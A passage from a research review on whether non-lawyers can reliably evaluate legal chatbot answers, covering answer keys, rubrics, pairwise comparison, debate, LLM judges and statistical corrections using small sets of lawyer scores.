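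Splitting barely improved agreement on relevance, and one pair of examples suggests why. A web hosting contract is dated April 6, 1999 but mentions a commencement date of April 1. The evaluation of an answer about the agreement date marks April 1 as missing. The evaluation of an answer about the *effective* date doesn't mention April 1, and it marks the chatbot's caution that the contract never defines the term as irrelevant. A lay reader can see that the two evaluations are hard to reconcile, but might not know which date matters for the client.

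### Which tags could a lay evaluator assign?

LeMAJ tested only legal experts, so the table below is inference. It assumes that the evaluator has the whole contract and that someone has already split the answer.

| Tag | What a lay evaluator could do | What needs a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Confirm names, dates, amounts and plain paraphrases | Confirm what a clause means in law |
| **Incorrect** | Spot a wrong number, a changed "may" or an invented quotation | Spot a wrong statement about enforceability or the effect of a merger |
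| **Irrelevant** | Reject assertions about a different subject | Decide whether a side issue could affect the client |
| **Missing** | Compare the answer with the labelled passages | Find exceptions and related clauses that nobody has labelled |

In the payment example, the assertion that an order form may set different terms is tagged irrelevant, but its relevance is hard to judge. A customer whose order form requires payment within ten days might consider it the most important part of the answer, so a lay evaluator who disagreed with the tag wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

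The missing tag seems the hardest to assign without legal training, because the evaluator has to know what a complete answer would contain. It was also hard for Claude Haiku, a small model that Enguehard and colleagues tested as a judge. On the Robin AI contracts, the experts found 857 missing points and 24 incorrect ones. Haiku initially found 445 missing points and no incorrect ones. After training on expert tags, it found around 700 missing points but still almost no incorrect ones. Today's models may do better, and human evaluators may make different mistakes.

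The researchers also used LeMAJ to decide which answers lawyers could skip. It cleared 51 of the 150 answers, which would have cut the experts' review time by roughly 30%. The experts gave the cleared answers an average correctness of 0.96, so a few still contained errors. Lay evaluators could similarly check the assertions that restate the contract and send those about its legal effect to a lawyer. They would first have to tell the two kinds apart, and a claim about legal effect such as "a merger needs consent" can easily be mistaken for a restatement of the clause.

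### Answer keys written by a language model

An LLM can also write an answer key from a contract. Singh, Surya and colleagues (2025), in *CON-QA*, gave GPT-4o-mini single pages from the 510 CUAD contracts and had it write questions with reference answers. The resulting dataset, CUAD-QA, has about 85,000 question-answer pairs, roughly ten per page. The questions call for simple facts, reasoning across several clauses, or summaries.

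A lay evaluator could compare a chatbot's answer with one of these keys in seconds, but would mainly learn whether the chatbot agrees with GPT-4o-mini. Singh and colleagues don't mention a lawyer checking the keys when they describe how they built the dataset. GPT-4o-mini was also given only one page at a time, so it could easily miss a definition or an exception elsewhere in the contract.

One of their sample questions asks whether an exclusivity clause covers all product categories in North America. The reference answer is that it covers all the categories listed in Exhibit B. Exhibits usually come at the end of a contract, so the model may have written this without seeing the list. If a newer chatbot read the whole contract and found that Exhibit B leaves out a category, an evaluator who trusted the reference answer might mark the better answer wrong.

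The samples may not come from real contracts. One gives an effective date of January 1, 2023, although CUAD came out in 2021. That sample seems more likely to be an invented illustration, though a contract can take effect years after the parties sign it.

Singh and colleagues created the dataset to test a privacy tool that replaces names and other sensitive details before sending a question to an outside LLM. The keys suit that purpose better, because the researchers mainly need to know whether hiding the details changes the answer. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, has stronger keys. Subject-matter experts wrote a long answer to each question and paired it with the supporting passage, so an evaluator can check separately whether a system found the right text and whether it answered correctly.

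### Contracts with planted flaws

If researchers alter a contract themselves, they know in advance what a good answer should find. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to plant 23,955 flaws in more than 7,500 versions of contracts from the CUAD and ContractNLI datasets. The flaws are ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural faults and inconsistencies. Each kind includes flaws that conflict with another part of the contract and flaws that conflict with outside law.

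A careful lay evaluator could confirm many of the conflicts within a contract by comparing the two passages. To confirm a conflict with outside law, the evaluator needs the relevant statute and enough knowledge to tell whether it applies. Conflicts within a contract also expose a weakness of span labels, because a chatbot can quote the labelled clause perfectly and still mislead the user if another clause contradicts it.

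CLAUSE itself relied largely on people who weren't lawyers. One legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, then three NLP experts checked individual flaws and accepted 98.58% of them. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.97 and 0.99. If each expert rejected about 1.4% of the flaws, a kappa of 0.97 would mean that two of them disagreed on only about 11 of the 13,275 they examined. That is remarkably consistent for a judgement about what counts as a meaningful legal contradiction, but it doesn't show that a lawyer would have agreed. The paper also describes the 13,275 flaws as a quarter of the dataset, but they would be more than half of the published total.

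The models' explanations of the flaws might easily persuade a lay evaluator. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations for CUAD contracts an average of 4.4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.8 for completeness. The four models tested each averaged 14% or less at identifying the law that a flaw violated. All four are now old, and current models would probably do better.

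Planted flaws work well for testing whether a model finds them, but poorly for judging its other objections. Roy Choudhury and colleagues count any reported flaw that doesn't overlap with a planted one as a false positive, but real contracts already contain flaws. The IT company's staff judged more than half of the CUAD sentences they read to be ambiguous. A lay evaluator who relied on the list of planted flaws would penalize a model for pointing out a real ambiguity in the original contract.

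## Do answer keys, rubrics and pairwise comparison make up for missing legal training?

Answer keys, rubrics and pairwise comparison help lay evaluators most when a legal expert has already decided the legal points and the evaluator only has to read carefully, and least when a sound answer uses reasoning the expert did not foresee. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers, law students and LLM judges scoring legal work. The experiments that included lay people are mostly from other fields.

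### A reference answer covers one route

Suppose the reference answer for the tenant facing eviction over a dog is that the landlord's spoken consent probably didn't change the lease, because the lease requires changes to be in writing. A lay evaluator can reject an answer that treats the spoken consent as settling the matter. Another answer might argue that the landlord can't withdraw the consent because the tenant relied on it. Some lawyers would defend that argument if the facts supported it, but it doesn't match the reference answer, and a lay evaluator can't tell it from a mistake.

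LLM judges have similar trouble. Nagl reports that the judge in the German benchmark BenGER, which had reference solutions, disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternative answers, so it is unclear how many good answers such judges reject.

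Awarding points doesn't solve the problem. Nagl discusses exams in which one issue decides whether another arises at all. Suppose a marking scheme gives four points for whether the tenant broke the lease and six for what the landlord can do about it. An answer that makes a good case for "no breach" has no reason to discuss the landlord's options, so it can get at most four points out of ten. Marking it out of four instead would allow it full marks for much less work. Nagl recommends writing separate criteria for each defensible route and having the examiner mark answers that take an unforeseen one. Lay evaluators would therefore need an option besides "correct" and "wrong" for answers that reach a different result by an argument the key doesn't cover.

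### Rubrics and the law left in them

A rubric can contain more of an expert's knowledge, because the expert decides in advance which points matter and how much each is worth. How much law the evaluator needs to know then depends on how the criteria are worded. A lay evaluator cannot check "applies the correct notice period" without knowing the law, but can check "gives the notice period as two months" by reading the answer. An expert can often rewrite criteria in this way, but it is hard to do for "weighs the arguments on both sides persuasively".

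*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIT, a dataset of rubrics made from about 24,000 Korean court judgments. For each case, an LLM drew up a tree of issues with the court's conclusion on each one. In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurer after a death. The insurer must pay if the death was an accident, which has to be sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or was already ill. Evaluators check whether an answer covers each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. An answer earns 5 points for the right final order, up to 2 for coverage and up to 3 for correct conclusions.

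Two groups of licensed lawyers scored 44 answers with these rubrics and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, which is high for free-text legal answers. The design made agreement easier. Half of the points depend on the final order, which is simple to check, and Lee and colleagues left out cases where the judge has discretion over the outcome. The lawyers also didn't have to form their own view of the law, because the court had supplied the conclusions. The result is encouraging for lay scoring because it suggests that much of the disagreement between lawyers comes from deciding what a good answer contains.

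But LLM judges still needed legal knowledge to apply the rubrics. The stronger models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while the small Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.20. Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient because it accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the one in the rubric. A lay evaluator could easily make the same mistake, for example by crediting an answer with the "external" issue when it only discusses whether the death was sudden. If the tree has four issues below the final order, that mistake can add 1.25 points out of 10.

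Splitting the task into smaller parts does not help with everything. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table shows agreement between physicians, corrected for chance. The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
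| **Correctness** | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| **Relevance** | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| **Communication of risks** | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A physician can often check a fact by reading one sentence, but judging whether a sentence is relevant or a warning is missing requires reading the whole answer. The legal experts who tested LeMAJ showed a milder version of this pattern. For missing warnings, a rubric works better than splitting up the answer, because an expert can list the warnings the answer should include. Lay evaluators could then check for each warning without having to think of it themselves.

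### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with pairwise comparison directly. Their 30 tasks come from a private collection of law-firm work owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They include revising an indemnity clause and outlining objections to a subpoena. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, such as precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work.

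The 51 lawyers alternated between the two formats, scoring an answer from each level with Harvey's rubric on one task and comparing three such answers in pairs on the next. There were 50 versions of each answer, so two lawyers rarely saw the same one. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank correlation with the intended order, all judgements on a task combined** | 0.908 | 0.150 |
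| **Single comparisons won by the answer from the higher level** | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| **Median time per judgement** | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 reflects the reliability of the lawyers as a group more than that of any one lawyer. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If every lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. Individual choices were much less dependable, matching the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, though the others had usually seen different versions of the answers.

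The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria rarely separated answers of different quality. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent with intermediate answers on single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent answer scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. Using more evaluators would not fix this, because they would all apply the same criteria.

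### The longer answer usually won

No lay evaluators took part, and answer length makes it hard to infer how they would have done. Someone who always chose the longer answer, without reading either, would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did. So even a perfect score from lay evaluators on these pairs would be no evidence that they could judge legal quality.

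Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by bringing back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer. The share of choices in favour of the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else, then

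$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length is 6% to 57%. The length effect may not all be bias, since a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the new versions may really have been better.

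Lawyers with up to seven years of experience chose the intended answer about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The less experienced lawyers may have relied more on answer length, and lay evaluators might do so even more, so the gap doesn't show that pairwise comparison needs little legal experience.

Pairwise comparison does have one advantage for lay evaluators. Seeing two answers side by side can help them notice a conflict, as with the two replies about the traffic ticket. Researchers could let evaluators report such conflicts to a lawyer instead of making them choose the better answer, and could pair answers of similar length.

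### Why rubrics do better in exam studies

Nagl's October 2026 review concludes that the most effective way to raise agreement between LLM judges and human graders is to write a rubric for the task. In one of the German exam studies it covers, giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a marking scheme raised its weighted kappa with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The scheme helped more than the solution. On four American law school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Such material does not always help, and the German material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with human graders.

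This is compatible with Yang's result because the studies made different comparisons. The exam studies measured how closely a judge agreed with human grades when it had a rubric and when it had less guidance. Yang and colleagues measured how well rubrics and pairwise choices each recovered an order that the team had created by prompting.

The answers also differed. Exam answers vary in which issues they discuss, and a rubric lists those issues. Yang's prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, so answers at every level might cover the same points, only more or less thoroughly. Nagl also notes that nobody had validated Harvey's rubrics against graded answers. On the American exams, where the professors' rubrics worked well, adding pairwise comparison brought no improvement.

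The choice also depends on what the researchers want to know. Pairwise comparison can rank two chatbots, but it can't show what share of their answers is correct, since the better of two answers may still be wrong. A rubric can show which points an answer missed.

Lay evaluators would probably mark the exams less accurately than GPT-5 did with the same marking scheme, because GPT-5 has a good deal of legal knowledge. Even that knowledge may not be enough, since GPT-4o gave high marks to the failed judgments in the Polish exam.

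### Two formats, opposite rankings

In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, two graduate students with legal training judged answers from four systems to 27 questions. They scored each answer on three criteria from 1 (best) to 5, and separately ranked the four answers to each question. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| System | Completeness | Factual grounding | Legal correctness | Average rank |
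|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1 (works in Vietnamese)** | 2.89 | 2.52 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| **B2 (translates the English question)** | 2.94 | 2.57 | 3.06 | 2.43 |
| **B3 (translates neither question nor statutes)** | 2.72 | 2.48 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| **B4 (translates the statutes into English)** | 2.80 | 2.69 | 3.07 | 2.33 |

B3 has the best score on every criterion but the worst average rank. The ranking is the exact reverse of the order for legal correctness. The differences are small and the two students agreed only modestly, so this could be chance. Or the students may have valued something in B4's answers that the criteria didn't cover.

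A more mundane possibility is that a student sometimes read the scale backwards, since 5 is usually the best score. This could also explain why the human scores for factual grounding tended to be worse where an automatic measure found better support in the statutes. There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but researchers can easily guard against it by starting with a few obviously good or bad answers and checking that evaluators score them in the right direction.

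### Who should write the criteria?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluation criteria differ depending on who writes them, in nutrition and mathematics teaching. In each field, five experts, five lay users and five LLMs wrote criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing three generated answers.

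On a question about breakfast cereal, a dietitian set limits, such as less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts listed. An LLM wrote that the answer should include a detailed assessment of the added sugar, a criterion that is hard to apply without knowing how much sugar is too much. Across the nutrition tasks, dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards, while lay users wrote none. Lay users considered layout from the start, but dietitians considered it only after seeing the answers.

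Lay people writing a rubric for the eviction question would probably behave similarly. They might well require plain language and a clear next step, but they would be unlikely to think of requiring a warning about the clause on written changes. A lay evaluator using a rubric relies on it for the law, so a legal expert needs to write or check the legal criteria. Lay people can add criteria about clarity.

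All three groups also wrote more criteria about features already in the answers after reading them. A lawyer who drafts a rubric after reading one chatbot's answers may therefore unintentionally favour that chatbot. But the experts also corrected mistakes at this stage. For example, one dietitian ruled out two diets that an answer had recommended. Szymanski and colleagues suggest involving experts before anyone sees the answers, and again afterwards if the budget allows.

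### Advice from an AI system

AI assistance can save evaluators a lot of searching. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles, most of which defendants never contest. Reviewers must check whether the creditor's papers meet legal requirements, and a case file averages about 55 pages. The assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the supporting quotations. With its help, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement, on average. On requirements that took a lot of searching, errors fell by up to 62%.

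The participants were not lay people, but the task was largely to answer a question about a document using a written checklist, so lay evaluators might benefit too. The quotations are probably important. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations with evidence to check could reduce the problem.

An experiment with people recruited online shows how badly advice can mislead. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), 450 people in Germany reported illegal social media posts and had to choose the provision of German law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggestion from an AI system with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions. A third had no help. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one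 post and wrong advice on another:

| Choices that were correct | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was right** | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| **When the AI was wrong** | 46.0% | 74.0% |

If these rates hold generally, the single suggestion gives better results only when the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. The AI's most harmful mistakes were nearly right, such as naming the provision on incitement to crime instead of the one on hate speech. These are also the mistakes a lay evaluator is least equipped to notice in a legal answer. Seeing arguments on both sides took longer (a median of 3.9 minutes against 3.4). Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote for their choices.

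### Debate between advisers

Another idea is to have two advisers argue for opposite answers and let a non-expert decide. Tests on long stories have had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 90 seconds with a story and the question, and reading an argument for each answer didn't make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), adding counter-arguments didn't help either.

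Debate worked better when the debaters could read the story and the judges could not. In that setting, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human judges did better after a debate than after questioning a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar design with LLM debaters and 30 human judges.

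A lay evaluator facing an outside-law question is in a similar position, since the debaters can quote law that the evaluator hasn't read. But every question in those experiments could be answered from the story. In a legal debate, one side could quote a real case that a later court had overruled, and the evaluator would depend on the other side to point this out.

The newest results, on science and technology, are modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, arguing for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

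Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs. However, the percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, and the higher score is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote brought accuracy to only 65.3%.

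## How can a small set of lawyer scores correct a large set of cheap ones?

Lay evaluators miss some legal errors even with a good rubric, but researchers can estimate how many by having lawyers score a fraction of the same answers. The methods for doing this come from epidemiology, survey research and the testing of LLM judges. No published study seems to have tried them on lay people scoring legal answers, so their value there is an inference.

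### Lay scores for everything, lawyers' scores for some

Suppose researchers want to know how often each of two chatbots gets tenancy law wrong. A sound design has four steps:

1. Lay evaluators mark every answer as correct or wrong, without knowing which chatbot wrote it.
2. Tenancy lawyers mark a random subset of each chatbot's answers without seeing the lay marks. Two lawyers mark each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements.
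3. Another lawyer plants known errors in some correct answers, and the researchers mix these in with the real ones.
4. The researchers calculate detection and false alarm rates for each chatbot and each type of error, then use them to correct the lay results.

The lawyers need to score answers without seeing the lay evaluators' marks, which can influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that showing an LLM judge's verdict to the people checking it biases their labels towards that verdict. Lawyers who saw that a lay evaluator had approved an answer might likewise approve it too readily, which would make the lay evaluator seem to miss fewer errors.

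Planted errors are useful because a random subset may contain few real ones. Planting makes errors more common than they are in real use, but this doesn't matter much. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of correct answers in the checked set, the corrected results stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average.

The detection rate depends on the mix of error types. Suppose lay evaluators catch 70% of internal contradictions but only 10% of missing exceptions. If the planted errors are half of each, the evaluators will catch 40% of them. But if nine in ten of the chatbot's real errors are missing exceptions and the rest are contradictions, they will catch only 16% of those. The researchers should therefore measure the detection rate for each type separately and weight the rates by the mix that lawyers find in the random subset.

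### From flagged answers to wrong answers

The share of answers that lay evaluators flag as wrong consists of real errors they caught and correct answers they rejected. Solving for the share that is really wrong gives

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. If lay evaluators flag 7.5% of answers, with a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the true error rate is (7.5 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 10%.

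Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies mistakes in the flagged share by four, and mistakes in the two rates can do just as much damage. Suppose the researchers estimate the detection rate from 20 wrong answers. Evaluators who really catch 30% of errors would catch six of the 20 on average, but they could easily catch more or fewer:

| Errors caught out of 20 | Estimated detection rate | Corrected error rate |
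|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 30% | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 45% | 6.3% |

They would catch three or fewer about 11% of the time, and nine or more about as often. If they catch six, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 12% to 54%, which gives a range of 5% to 36% for the chatbot's error rate.

The lawyers' marks alone give a better estimate than the lay marks on all the other answers, corrected in this way. If the lawyers found those 20 errors in a random sample of 200 answers, the error rate estimated from their marks is between 6% and 15%.

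The false alarm rate needs even more data. If evaluators reject 10 of 200 correct answers, the true rate could be from 2.4% to 9%. At 2.4% the corrected error rate is 18%, and at 9% it is below zero, which is impossible. In one part of *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, for example, one of the judge's two rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

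The correction is therefore most useful when the evaluators are good or when many studies can share one large set of checked answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that existing studies typically give no confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares peer reviews by people and by AI, shows how to calculate one. Its LLM judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs of items and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the interval, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and redrawing both recognition rates to reflect their uncertainty. A legal study could resample questions in the same way.

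### Borrowing rates from another system

It is tempting to measure the rates on one chatbot and reuse them for the next. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, evaluators caught 30% of System A's errors but only 10% of System B's, with a false alarm rate of 5% for both:

| | Flagged | Corrected with A's rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
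| **System B** | 6% | 4% | 20% |

Correcting both systems with A's rates widens B's mistaken lead from 1.5 points to 6.

Fiedler simulated the same problem with two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points. When the detection rate minus the false alarm rate was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared rates gave a worse comparison than leaving the scores uncorrected. Fiedler recommends reporting the detection rate minus the false alarm rate for each model, with a confidence interval for the gap between the two values. Researchers shouldn't share rates if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero, because a real gap is easy to miss in a small sample.

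### Adding the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simpler method that also works for scores on a scale. It takes the average cheap score and adds the average difference between expert and cheap scores on the subset that has both:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \text{mean lay score} + \text{mean of (lawyer's score} - \text{lay score)}$$

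Suppose lay evaluators give 2,000 answers an average of 7.4 out of 10. Lawyers and lay evaluators both score another 100 answers, chosen at random, and the lawyers average 6.1 while the lay evaluators average 7.6. The lawyers' average is 1.5 points lower, so the corrected mean is 7.4 − 1.5 = 5.9. This is slightly below the lawyers' own average because the lay evaluators scored the 100 answers 0.2 points higher than the 2,000, which suggests that the 100 were a slightly better batch.

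The method works whatever errors the lay scores contain, provided the lawyers score a random subset of the answers. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". It helps more when the differences between the lawyers' and lay scores vary less. If the lawyers' scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the lay scores 2 and the differences 1.5, the corrected mean is accurate to within about 0.31 points, compared with 0.49 for the lawyers' scores alone. If the differences also have a standard deviation of 2.5, the lay scores don't make the mean any more accurate.

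Researchers can give poor lay scores less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result stays unbiased with any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the expert scores alone. With the best weight and 2,000 extra lay scores, 100 lawyer scores are worth this many:

| Correlation between lay and lawyer scores | 100 lawyer scores are worth |
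|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 118 |
| 0.6 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 256 |

Marks from the lay evaluators who catch 30% of System A's errors and reject 5% of its correct answers have a correlation of only 0.28 with the truth. Adding 2,000 of these marks improves the estimate about as much as adding eight lawyer marks. Marks from evaluators who catch 90% of errors would improve it more than doubling the number of lawyer marks would. Lay scoring could therefore save a good deal of money on document questions but very little on outside-law questions.

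Each chatbot needs its own lawyer scores, because the average difference may vary between chatbots. But the method avoids the problem of borrowed rates, and it remained fairly reliable in Fiedler's simulations where the shared correction failed.

### Could a lay evaluator take a lawyer's seat?

These corrections fix averages. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether a substitute is as good as one more member of the expert panel. Their test needs at least three people who score the same 50 to 100 items:

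1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, check whether the substitute or the left-out expert is closer to the remaining experts. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Test whether the substitute does at least as well as the left-out expert, with an allowance for being cheaper. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points when the panel consists of experts.
4. Repeat this for every expert. The substitute passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

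Fan and colleagues used this test, without any allowance, to compare their LLM judge with three legal experts on Swiss law exams. The judge, which took the lowest of three models' scores, passed against all three experts. They had also tried other judges and combinations, apparently on the same 50 answers, so the result may slightly overstate how well the chosen judge performs.

To apply the test to lay evaluators, researchers would first have to define the substitute, which could be one person or a rule such as "wrong if two of five object". Three or more lawyers would then score the same answers. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately, so a substitute that passed on contract questions would still need to be tested on divorce questions.

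An evaluator who approves everything can pass this test. Suppose three lawyers agree perfectly that 10 of 100 answers are wrong. The evaluator ties with each left-out lawyer on 90 answers and loses on 10. This 10-point shortfall is below the allowance of 20, and 100 answers are enough to make that difference statistically significant, so the evaluator passes without finding any errors. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight. If the wrong answers count as much in total as the correct ones, the shortfall becomes 50 points and the evaluator fails.

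Lawyers may also be unable to score all the same answers, since a fair study lets them skip questions outside their field. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by letting different people score different items. Each item gets three human scores, and the test measures how agreement changes when the substitute's score replaces one of them. By default, a substitute may increase disagreement by up to 10%, and about 100 items are often enough for the test. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt.

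Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 after correcting for chance. The law students who rated simplified insurance clauses reached 0.10, which is too low for the test to be informative. A substitute can also pass by matching most of the panel, even if the minority it disagrees with are the lawyers who know about a recent change in the law.

If only one lawyer is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether an LLM or a non-expert comes closer to that lawyer's scores. This shows which of the two to prefer, but not whether either is good enough.

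### The other cheap scorer

An LLM judge costs less than a lay evaluator and probably knows more law. On political texts, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent LLMs agreed with trained coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and much better than crowd workers did. But an LLM judge's scores, like a lay evaluator's, need to be checked against lawyers' scores.

Han and colleagues compared an LLM judge, GPT-5.5, with human reviewers in both parts of LEGALSCOPE. The scores of two practising lawyers, averaged, were the standard for the arguments based on real cases:

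| Correlation between the judge and human reviewers | Single answers | Averages for 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions with reference answers** | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| **Arguments based on real cases** | 0.31 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.31 is too weak for judging single answers, and adding the judge's scores would make 100 lawyer scores only about as informative as 110. For whole models the correlation is 0.70, but the rank correlation is only 0.46. Much of that difference is probably due to one very weak model, which both the judge and the lawyers put last by a wide margin. The two lawyers' averages for the models correlated at 0.84, so the judge was a poorer guide than a second lawyer.

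The judge also gave its highest scores on real cases to two versions of GPT-5.5, the model it runs on. The lawyers ranked them seventh and ninth, but scored only ten prompts, while the judge's ranking covers 276, so the difference doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Han and colleagues hid the models' names but say the judge might still score its own style higher. They call for more answers scored by two lawyers, and for an independent judge, before automatic scores replace expert review.

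Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, had three Bangladeshi lawyers and Gemini 2.5 Pro score four models' answers to 50 legal questions from a Facebook group:

| Model | Lawyers (out of 5) | LLM judge (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | 4.25 | 3.61 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 3.55 | 3.27 |
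| **Llama 3 70B** | 3.38 | 3.18 |

The lawyers and the judge ranked the same two models highest, but in opposite order. When Aftahee and colleagues compared those two models question by question, the lawyers' preference for GPT-4.1 Mini was statistically significant (p = 0.001) and the judge's preference for Gemini was not (p = 0.355). In a stricter test that covered all four models at once, the top two did not differ significantly in either set of scores, so the evidence that the lawyers and the judge disagree is weaker than the question-by-question comparison suggests.

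The lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini much higher for clarity and somewhat higher for completeness and factual accuracy, but rated Gemini higher for conciseness. A lay panel might therefore have noticed the difference in clarity that the judge missed, though perhaps not the legal differences.

Using a lay panel and an LLM judge together is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the two may overlook the same faults. In dietetics and mental health, lay users agreed with an LLM judge on 80% of choices, and experts agreed with it less often.

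### Sending only the doubtful answers to lawyers

Researchers can save lawyers' time by sending them only the answers that are hard to score. Nakamura and colleagues found that LLMs disagreed most on texts that people also disagreed about, so they suggest using disagreement among LLMs to choose cases for human review. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model to predict whether a judge's score will be close to an expert's. A legal study could train a similar model on the answers that lawyers have already scored.

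Neither method helps with an error that nobody notices. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and all five lay evaluators spot the same 30 errors and miss the other 70. Each also rejects 5% of the correct answers at random. If lawyers read every answer that at least one evaluator rejects, they read about 234 answers and find 30 errors. All five evaluators approved the other 766, but 70 of those are wrong. That is an error rate of 9%, barely below the 10% for the whole set. Unanimous verdicts from the nine LLM judges in Kohli's sentence test were wrong about as often.

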